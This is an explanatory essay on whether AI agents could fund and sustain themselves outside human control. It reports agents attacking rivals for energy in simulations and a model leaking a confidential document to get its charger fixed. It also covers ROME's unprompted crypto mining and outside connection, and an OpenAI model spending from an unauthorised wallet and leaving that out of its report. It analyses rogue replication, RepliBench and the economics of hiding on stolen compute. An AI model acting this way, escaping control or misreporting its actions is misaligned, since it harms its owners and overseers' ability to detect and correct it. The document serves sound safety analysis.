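Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen on 19 February 2026, "Bro, this is wrong", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He mainly objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". The longer an AI system runs without people judging its work, the further it can drift from what they want. He wrote that for now this produces "slop" instead of solutions to useful problems. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued, a longer feedback distance increases the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity.

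The 14-day run supports the first part of this, because an agent wrote hundreds of proposals that no customer had asked for and nobody stopped it. According to Automaton's documentation, the creator can read the agent's logs and inspect its changes, which partly addresses the problem. But this helps only if the creator actually checks, and the project's main attraction is that the agent can run without anyone checking it.

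Buterin also disputed that Automaton was sovereign, because it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank quotes him accusing Wen of encouraging people to ignore their reliance on centralised companies, a reliance that Ethereum exists to reduce. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* similarly argues that adding a wallet to an agent doesn't decentralise the model behind it.

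Buterin's second objection weakens his first. If Automaton depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies can help to stop it, which makes the irreversible outcome less likely. Removing that dependence would make Wen's claim more accurate and Buterin's first worry more serious. Buterin would presumably reject Automaton with or without the dependence. He wrote in January 2025 that AI should be like "mecha suits for the human mind", extending what people can do, and that creating independent, self-replicating intelligent life was AI "done wrong".

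An agent can replace some of its suppliers more easily than others. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused to serve it, it could use a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware. Conway Cloud already offers one, Kimi K2.5. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. They argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely.

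Hosts are harder to replace quickly. When build or die took its first season offline, an agent could have survived only if it had already copied itself to another company's machines and could pay to run there. Conway's agents face the same risk as long as they all run on Conway Cloud.

Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain, but issuers can freeze some of the currencies held in it. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the USDC at a particular address, and did so in 2022 after the United States sanctioned a service called Tornado Cash. An agent could hold ether or bitcoin instead and accept the swings in price. However, its host still has to pay for electricity, probably in ordinary money. To convert the agent's payments, the host would normally use an exchange, and regulated exchanges must identify their customers.

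Qu and colleagues suggest using this dependence deliberately, through laws that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds. The people who launched the agent or profited from it would remain liable for harm. These measures would matter most for an agent with customers and several hosts. The agents on build or die were much easier to stop, because their users only had to leave the deposit alone.

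## Experiments in which AI agents must earn energy to stay active

The agents on build or die stopped when their deposits ran out, but the published figures don't show whether the prospect of stopping changed what they did. Threatening to cut off an agent's supplies helps people control it only if the agent takes the threat into account, and an agent that takes the threat too seriously may put its supplies ahead of its work.

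Several research groups have run simulations in which language models spend energy to act and drop out when they have none left. Automaton is designed to economise when its balance falls, but these groups tested whether a model would do so, or do something worse, on its own initiative.

### A grid world with no stated goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They adapted the setup from Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put, and 150 to create a new agent. Some squares hold an energy source that provides 50 units. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, or attack it, which removes the neighbour and transfers its energy to the attacker.

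The instructions include the warning "If your energy drops below zero, you die and are removed from the world," but no command to survive. At each step, the agent receives its own notes from the last three steps and a list of what is nearby. It must then give its "thoughts and feelings," followed by an action.

The models foraged well when alone on a grid with plenty of energy. GPT-4.1 had nearly 3,000 units of energy after 200 steps, and all the models travelled further than a random walk would have. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents reproduced without being told to, and the population grew exponentially. The instructions list reproduction among the available actions, so this may only show that the model uses the options it has.

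To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and taking its neighbour's energy could at most double that. In a different test, they ordered a single agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe path, while others had to cross a poison zone and were warned in the instructions that they would die soon after stepping on it.

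| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
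| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

(The sharing column is for trials without the game sentence.) Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials. Some agents explained their attacks to their targets. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked, and in many trials the two agents searched for energy together until both ran out. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this very well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models and neither attacked.

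The poison had a clearer effect. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. If each model had six trials in each condition, the total fell from 18 out of 18 to 6 out of 18, which is very unlikely to be chance.

It is less clear that these agents put survival ahead of the task, because an agent that dies on the way collects no treasure. The models that always obeyed got about 7 squares north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have stopped them before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that refused could have correctly judged that the order was impossible to carry out.

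A related experiment shows how much the setting matters. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) ran 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a smaller grid world and raised the food that each copy used per turn from 2 units to 7. The number of attacks fell from about 80 to 19 because the agents died sooner and the game lasted 20 turns instead of 60. Attacks made up roughly a tenth of all actions either way. Most conditions had only one run, but a Claude model attacked often here, while the two Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's test never did.

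### Paying for every token

On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, thinking is free. A step costs 2 units whether the model writes ten words beforehand or a thousand. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged for the thinking itself and told their agents to survive. Each time a model generates text, it pays

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens it writes, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For 2,000 tokens, a model of size 4 pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 units, and a model of size 9 pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 3 = 90.

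Five small models lived together for 30 rounds. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds, each of which produced a different selection of jobs. The jobs were exam questions, 12 per round, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Each round went as follows:

1. Every agent recommends an action to every agent, including itself.
2. Each agent chooses whether to answer a question, donate energy or do nothing, which costs 10 units.
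3. The agents that chose a question try to answer it. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same question split the reward.

An agent with no energy becomes inactive until another agent donates some. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own energy in half of the runs and the total energy of all the agents in the other half.

| Model and size | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Energy spent per round, own-energy goal | Rounds active, shared goal | Share of actions spent donating, shared goal |
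|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (4) | 30.0 | 127 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (4) | 30.0 | 104 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 30.0 | 140 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 14.0 | 330 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 5.2 | 451 | 10.4 | 0% |

The larger models ran out of energy much sooner, only partly because they were charged more energy per token. The larger Qwen3.5 was charged 1.5 times as much per token as the smaller one but used more than three times as much energy overall, so it must have written about twice as many tokens.

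Hansen and colleagues also ran a version without the size penalty, in which every model used 0.015 units of energy per token. Dividing the energy each model used by its rate per token gives the approximate number of tokens it wrote per round under the own-energy goal. The larger Qwen3.5 wrote about 10,200 tokens without the penalty and 10,000 with it, when each token used three times as much energy. For all five models, the two figures are within about 5% of each other. The instructions stated the rate, and the penalty left the two larger models inactive in every run, yet the models apparently didn't write less to save energy. They may not have been able to, since small models have limited control over how long they reason.

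The agents did respond to the goal. None donated when given the own-energy goal. With the shared goal, the smaller models repeatedly revived the two larger ones, which received 59 donations over the five runs. Gemma gave away so much energy that it ran out in two of the runs. But the donations were a poor way to raise the group's total, because the larger models earned less than half the energy they used. The donors may have misjudged this or prioritized keeping every agent active over raising the total.

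Hansen and colleagues then halved the number of jobs to six per round. With the own-energy goal, the three smallest models still stayed active for all 30 rounds. This was a mild test, because the five agents could each attempt only one question per round and so never needed more than five.

They also let agents sabotage a job by using 10 units to cancel its reward. Only Qwen3 did so, four times in all, and only with the own-energy goal. This rarity is weak evidence of good will, because sabotage used up the agent's turn and rivals could still choose from 11 other jobs. Recommendations let agents hurt rivals while giving up less. With the own-energy goal, agents more often steered several others toward the same question while choosing something else themselves.

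### Elections, loans and broken promises

In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang asked whether agents would start to lend and bargain without being told how. Each of their 24 main simulated worlds had six identical agents, all running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it used its model. New energy came only from solving three daily cybersecurity puzzles, which yielded 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, transfer energy and elect a leader. In most worlds the leader decided who got the puzzles, but in six the leader had no power and the program assigned them at random.

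Energy was scarcer here than in the Energy Society. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, an agent used its model about 23 times a day, which brought its total energy use to almost 5 units a day. At that rate, its starting energy would last less than eight days. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

By emergence, Zhang and Shang mean economic relations that agents form without being told to and that have consequences in the program's records. Talk alone doesn't count:

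- A transfer counts as support if it saves an agent that couldn't otherwise pay its next daily charge.
- A loan needs a message about a debt and a repayment within a day.
- A vote for a favour counts only if the request, the vote, the election win and the promised puzzle follow in that order.

This precaution is sensible because a simple text search found 169 possible promises but wrongly counted requests and hypothetical remarks among them. The definition of "spontaneous" is looser, since Zhang and Shang supplied the elections and the transfer tool, and the models had already been trained on human writing about loans and politics.

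By this standard, the agents did develop an economy. They made 86 transfers in the 12 worlds, averaging about 1.6 units, although two worlds had none. Agents made 20 loans across all 24 worlds. One agent asked another for its vote and promised it a puzzle, but after winning the election it gave the puzzles to others. It later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

Two further tests show that the support depended on the consequences of running out of energy rather than on the instruction to survive. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang deleted the sentence that told the agents to survive. The agents made 46 transfers, compared with 41 in matching worlds that had the sentence. In another four, they still displayed the energy balances but let agents continue at zero, and transfers fell from 41 to 1. Nearly all of this drop came from the GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made few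 transfers to begin with.

The agents that were in no danger of running out of energy still competed for work. They promised one another puzzles 36 times, compared with 9 in the matching worlds, and DeepSeek agents accounted for the whole increase.

### A robot that couldn't reach its charger

Energy in these simulations is only a number, but *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) gave language models control of a small wheeled robot with a real battery. The models chose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo or returning to the charging dock. Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks related to delivering butter in an office. Three people steered the same robot for comparison.

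| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages at the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for the recipient to take the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
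| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

These were among the best models of October 2025, so newer ones may score higher. In one failure, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for the charger six seconds later, which was too soon. The instructions had told it to go back and charge after the delivery, so its leaving doesn't show that it was worried about its battery.

A more famous incident happened earlier, while the researchers were still setting up the test. The robot's battery was running down and the dock malfunctioned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had reported a $2 fee to the FBI in Vending-Bench, was controlling the robot, and the program repeated the instruction to dock after every failure. At first the model gave sensible advice, such as checking the dock's power and asking a person to move the robot closer. After more than 20 failures, it was writing a therapy report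 on its "docking anxiety", quoting the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and composing a musical about the dock.

In the published excerpts, the battery is at 19% on both the first attempt and the twenty-fifth. The text became stranger while the robot's situation barely changed, so the repeated instruction probably contributed more to the breakdown than the low battery did. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the breakdown with newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis.

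The incident led the researchers to try another test. They made a model believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without realising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers don't describe a matching trial with a full battery, so the models might have done the same anyway. If the offer did make a difference, anyone who could promise an agent power, including someone trying to steal information, would have influence over it.

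### A drive, a task or a story

A model might protect its energy for at least three reasons. It might have a survival drive, favouring its own continued operation whatever its task. It might only need the energy to finish its task, which would make energy an instrumental goal. Or it might be imitating the many stories in its training data in which a starving character fights for food.

GPT-4o and the two Gemini models attacked a neighbour when they had no task, which is the best evidence for a survival drive. But rules about energy, death and killing strongly suggest that the aim is to stay alive, and companies train models to infer what a user wants from such hints. The results in the table also don't fit a general survival drive well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials yet always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but gave its energy away.

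Task pursuit explains more of the results than a survival drive does. When Hansen and colleagues changed the goal from the agent's own energy to the group's, Gemma's donations rose from none to almost a third of its actions, even though the threat of deactivation stayed the same. A strong survival drive should have prevented some of those donations. Zhang and Shang's agents kept competing for puzzles after energy had stopped mattering, which also suggests an interest in the work. Their other comparison can't separate the two explanations, because once nobody needs energy, an agent has no reason to transfer any, whether it cares about survival or only about its task.

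The evidence on imitation comes mainly from a test in which Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" but kept the rules the same. GPT-4o then attacked in one of six trials, down from five. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct and not strategic play. It could equally mean that GPT-4o had been imitating a story about starvation and switched to one about a friendly game. An agent that cared about survival would also attack less if it learned that its death was pretend, so both explanations predict the drop. The drop may also be partly luck, since with six trials in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it.

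Imitation is the most natural explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's musical, which did nothing to charge the robot.

A better experiment would give an agent a task it can do best by letting itself run out of energy, and would describe the rules without mentioning death or killing. If the agent kept itself running anyway, that would be hard to explain without something like a drive to survive. The shared goal in the Energy Society comes close to this design, but an agent there could usually help the group more by staying active.

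Why the agents behave as they do matters to an operator. If they mostly pursue their tasks, a threat to cut their supplies will influence them only to the extent that it endangers the task. If they imitate stories, a small change in the instructions may make them safer, but a stranger's message could undo that effect.

### What the simulations leave out

An agent that "dies" in these experiments receives no more messages from the program. The model keeps serving other users, and a capable model may infer that it is being tested. The agents also can't do what a real agent might try when its money runs low, such as asking its sponsor for more or moving to a cheaper host. And the program always has paid work available, with clear rules and honest payment.

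In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with real money. They put six agents on the internet with a fixed balance of $600 and left them to find ways to earn more. None earned enough to keep going. In May 2026 the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami.

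The agents faced obstacles that don't exist in grid worlds. Websites required phone numbers and proof that the user was human, so the researchers had to create accounts for the agents. Forum users dismissed the agents' posts as "slop". Early on, the software woke sami every five minutes through the night, which cost a few cents each time and used up most of its daily budget.

The agents reacted to the shortage by posting less and writing more carefully. They also worked on a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer if its old one failed. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape, though people were watching and could stop any agent.

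These agents are no better evidence of a survival drive. The software's standard instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues deleted that instruction and described the agents as "artificial life" instead. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from the agents' own tendencies.

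They also found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it running. Agents in the Energy Society did not have to find problems, because every round began with a list of 12 questions and their prices.

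## Can an AI system with no sponsor pay for its own computers?

The OpenLife agents kept running because researchers paid them an allowance. An agent that nobody permits or funds would have to cover its costs some other way, so people couldn't use the simplest way of stopping it, cutting off its money. It would need a copy of its own model, an income or something to steal, and computers that stay on. AI systems can do parts of this in tests, but none is known to have done all of it in the real world.

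### METR's 2024 analysis

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined this possibility in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". In its scenario, a model escapes its developer's control, for example because someone steals or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Copies of the model then earn money, honestly or not, and spend it on computers to run more copies. They scatter and hide these computers so that the authorities can't shut them all down.

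METR looked for a barrier that would stop the agents and found no decisive one. It calculated that agents with 5% of the market in one common type of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought that having no legal identity would make buying computers only slightly harder, partly because ordinary shops sell gaming graphics cards that can run AI models. Hiding the computers would take more skill, but after talking to experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of them hidden.

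If a data-centre processor rents for $2 an hour, $200 million would rent about 11,400 of them for a year. But the 5% share is an assumption. The market is big enough to support many agents, but this calculation doesn't show that they could win a share of it from experienced criminals while banks and police fought back. The eight agents on build or die, which sold legal services, took in about a dollar in total.

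METR's later assessments of specific models were more reassuring. In 2025 it found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication, and it then classed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as one such improvement. Newer models are now more capable than both.

### What RepliBench measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, turned the problem into a set of tests called RepliBench, which it published in April 2025. The tests cover four abilities:

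- obtaining the model's weights from wherever the developer stores them
- obtaining money and computers, which includes passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider
- installing a working copy on the new computers
- keeping that copy running for a long time

The original version had 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted how often at least one succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the first round, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. Requiring only one success in ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has a better than even chance of meeting that standard. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They were weakest at passing identity checks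 and at setting up copies that would last.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top five models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the computers afterwards.

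A 60% success rate is further from replication than it sounds, because a real agent would have to complete every stage in sequence. With a 60% chance at each of the four stages, it would complete them all only 13% of the time. A second try at each stage would raise that to about 50%, so a lot depends on whether the agent can try again after a failure. It loses some time if a program won't install, but a bank that notices something odd may close the account and alert others.

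AISI cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to without being asked. In its tests up to 2025, AISI found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

In a newer assessment, carried out in February and March 2026 with the cooperation of several AI companies, METR examined whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment" inside a company, running there without its knowledge or permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and a few of these came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. But METR thought that surviving a determined effort to shut down such a deployment was well beyond the agents' abilities.

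METR also says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. But the list includes only incidents that someone noticed, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported worse ones.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

The best-known case of an agent apparently making money without permission occurred during the training of ROME, an open model from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks with software tools inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and the training program reinforced whatever behavior led to success.

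*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and others like traffic from cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the relevant steps itself.

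ROME had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining, and in one case it had opened a connection from the sandbox to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The team called these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The team then collected examples of unsafe behaviour from its logs and built new training data to discourage such behaviour.

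The team's phrase combines two explanations that don't fit together well, because something instrumental helps an agent reach a goal, while a side effect serves no purpose. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) leans toward the instrumental explanation, in line with Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument.

The evidence seems to suggest, though not conclusively, that the mining was a by-product of training. If mining had helped ROME earn rewards, training should have made it more common, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. The team doesn't mention a wallet that ROME could spend from or anything it tried to buy. ROME's training material included a huge amount of public code and computer administration. Intruders often install mining software on other people's servers, so ROME may well have learned the steps from that material and tried them while exploring.

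Mining would also have been a bad way to pay for computing. A processor that rents for $2 an hour costs $48 a day. If mining on the same processor earns $1 a day, which is probably generous, the agent would need 48 stolen processors to rent one, and it would do much better to run on the stolen ones. To establish why ROME mined, it would help to know who controlled the address that received the coins and what ROME wrote in its reasoning before it started.

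On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on a test version of the Ethereum network, which required small fees in test tokens that have little real value. The model failed to get free tokens, then paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). According to its logs, it considered whether this was allowed and decided it was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report.

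This was resource-seeking in Omohundro's sense, although on a tiny scale. The model needed money for its task and took it. ROME's mining used far more valuable resources but had no apparent purpose. Neither system is known to have tried to pay for its own operation.

Training could plausibly explain the wallet case without a survival drive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies reward models for solving problems aggressively with whatever they can find. A model trained this way might take computing power if it needed more for a task. It would have less reason to keep the computers afterward, unless the task was open-ended.

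### What a success costs

An agent that wants to pay its way honestly has to sell work. Counting failed attempts, its average cost per success is

cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success.

If an attempt costs $100, each success costs on average $200 when the chance of success is 50%, $1,000 when it is 10%, and $10,000 when it is 1%.

Longer tasks cost more per attempt and give the agent more opportunities to fail. METR measures a model's reliability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate. If so, an agent with a 10-hour horizon would complete a 20-hour task 25% of the time and a 40-hour task 6% of the time. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a failure rate that declines during the task fits about as well. Ord thinks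 Hamilton is probably right.

One formula covers both versions:

P = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, with wide margins of error, and at about 0.37 for people.

The table below assumes a horizon of 10 hours and a computing cost of $10 per hour of task length. Human freelancers charge $50 an hour for the same work.

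| Length of task | Freelancer's price | Chance of success, k = 1 | Cost per success, k = 1 | Chance of success, k = 0.7 | Cost per success, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $250 | 71% | $71 | 65% | $77 |
| 10 hours | $500 | 50% | $200 | 50% | $200 |
| 20 hours | $1,000 | 25% | $800 | 32% | $617 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | 6% | $6,400 | 16% | $2,490 |
| 80 hours | $4,000 | 0.4% | $204,800 | 5% | $15,600 |

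The agent makes a good profit on short tasks but loses a lot of money on long ones. It breaks even on tasks of about 23 hours if the failure rate is constant and 33 hours if the rate declines. Results under the two assumptions differ most for the longest tasks, where METR has the fewest measurements.

Cheaper computing helps less than better reliability. With a constant failure rate, halving the cost of computing raises the break-even length from 23 hours to 33, while doubling the horizon raises it to 46. With a declining failure rate, halving the cost gives a break-even length of 56 hours and doubling the horizon gives 67.

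The table also leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt succeeded. If a person paid $60 an hour spent a fifth of the task's length checking each attempt, that would add $12 per hour of the task, more than the computing costs. An agent with no sponsor could use a second model to check the work instead. If that model caught half of the failures and never rejected good work, the agent would deliver 50 good results and 25 bad ones from 100 attempts at a 10-hour task, and clients who receive one bad result in three are unlikely to come back.

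Starting a business may be harder than running one. If finding clients, setting up payments and building a website is a single 160-hour task, the agent has a 0.8% chance of completing it with a 10-hour horizon and k at 0.7. Each attempt costs $1,600, so the agent would need about $200,000 on average to succeed once, before making its first sale.

But a business can succeed or fail in stages. If the agent could split the work into sixteen 10-hour steps and repeat each one until it worked, the total cost would be only 16 × $200, or $3,200. It would have to notice every failed step and undo the damage. The gap between $3,200 and $200,000 is much larger than any likely error in the price of computing, so an agent's ability to recognise and repair its own mistakes could matter more than what it pays for servers. In the tests described earlier, agents were often poor at checking their own work.

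The horizon is also uncertain. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports METR's estimates from June, which range from 11.3 hours to more than 270. METR got the low figure by counting cheating as failure and the high one by counting it as success. With a horizon of 270 hours, the agent would complete the 160-hour task more than 60% of the time for either value of k. The low figure is probably the better guide to honest income, since cheating that gets past an automatic scorer won't usually satisfy a client. METR also doesn't consider its test reliable at the high end.

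Even the low figure may not last, because an agent with a 10-hour horizon needs four doublings to reach 160 hours and have an even chance of completing the whole task. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months or faster. If that trend continued and agents improved as quickly at other kinds of work, four doublings would take 32 months or less.

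### Stealing computers instead of renting them

An AI agent that runs on stolen processors doesn't have to earn enough to cover its computing costs, so it needs no clients, bank account or identity papers. It can run only as long as it stays hidden.

Suppose an agent needs eight processors to run a large model, and renting them would cost $384 a day. If the owner has the same chance of discovering the theft every day, the agent runs on average for

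1 ÷ daily chance of discovery

days before it has to move.

| Daily chance of discovery | Average time before discovery | Rent avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | $38,400 |
| 10% | 10 days | $3,840 |
| 50% | 2 days | $768 |

If breaking into another system is comparable to a 10-hour task in the earlier table, it costs the agent $200 in computing. On these numbers, the agent gains more from theft than it spends, even when the owner usually finds out within two days. Theft therefore looks more practical than freelancing, which is a reason to worry about theft.

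However, the calculation treats each discovery as a small setback. A hosting company that stops being paid only has to close the account, but the victim of a break-in has reason to investigate, fix the weakness and warn others who have it. If all the agent's copies got in the same way, they could all lose their computers at once. So Qu and colleagues' persistence condition, that copies must appear faster than they are removed, may be harder to meet for agents that break into computers than for agents that rent them. An agent with no host also can't plan its next break-in, because it isn't running.

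Large thefts are also easier to notice. The OpenAI model's unauthorised spending went undetected for 91 days, until an audit on 25 September, but it involved only a few nearly worthless tokens. ROME's activity set off a firewall. Eight processors running all month would add about $11,500 to a cloud bill. A small company would probably question that, but a very large one might not.

The easiest place to steal computing may therefore be inside the company that developed the model. The company already holds the weights and has thousands of processors, which AI agents have legitimate reasons to use. One more job could be hard to spot among the others, and a hidden copy of the model would not have to get past the company's external defences. This is why METR is interested in rogue deployments within AI companies. The company pays for the computers and is also best placed to stop the theft, provided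 it keeps track of what they are doing. After the wallet incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of the model activity, according to Grigera Naón.

An agent running on stolen computing time still has a sponsor in the sense that someone unknowingly pays its running costs. In Emerson's terms, the agent still depends on the computers' owner, who can cut off its supply at any time but has no reason to until they discover the theft. The agent also needs the owner to keep the electricity on, replace failed processors and employ the people who do this work.

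## How many people AI systems need to keep existing

Many people outside the company that owns a processor help keep it running. Line workers repair the power grid, engineers make new chips, and miners dig up the quartz and copper that go into chips and cables. If all these people stopped working, every AI system would eventually stop too, however much money it had. Their labour is therefore a last safeguard. How long it lasts depends on how many of them AI systems need and how quickly machines could replace them.

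### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The design, described in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), starts with a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Robots would pave the site by melting soil with focused sunlight. They would then dig up more soil, extract metals and other elements, cast and cut parts, and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy. The group called its figures crude estimates, and nobody has built such a factory.

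Whether a factory can copy itself depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, energy and information that it can supply. The group asked about each of these:

- Matter: can the factory extract every material it needs, and make and assemble every part?
- Energy: can it generate enough power in the right form?
- Information: can it control the whole process without help from outside?

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a factory could supply 90–96% of its own matter. Earth would send the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The studies looked at factories that made particular products, not copies of themselves, so these figures may be too high for a self-copying factory.

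A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If the number of factories doubled every year, as in the group's simplest growth plan, there would be 512 in the tenth working year. The 256 new ones would need 1,024 tonnes of imports, about 41 times the group's estimate of what one Apollo mission could carry. If Earth sent 40 tonnes a year, the factories could make only ten copies a year, no matter how many already existed. Whoever supplied the last 4% could therefore limit or stop the system's growth.

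### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Some elements are rare. The amount of soil that a factory must process for each kilogram of itself is

R = O ÷ (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the group took to be 93%. Lunar soil is about 13% iron but only 0.0014% copper. If iron makes up half of a 100-tonne factory, the robots have to process about 400 tonnes of soil to get it. If the factory also contains just 100 kilograms of copper, they have to process about 7,500 tonnes. Importing those 100 kilograms would save about 7,100 tonnes of digging and refining.

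Three complete lists of materials showed the same pattern. Closure was already above 90% with 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. Reaching 100% took 45 tonnes for a factory made from 18 carefully chosen elements, and 2,984 tonnes for one made from the 84 elements in the list based on American industry.

Parts cause a similar problem, because a factory may need a new machine to make a new part, and that machine has parts of its own. If each part requires on average half a new part to make it, a design with 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and then stops. With 0.9 new parts, it grows to 10,000. With one or more, it never stops growing, so full closure is impossible.

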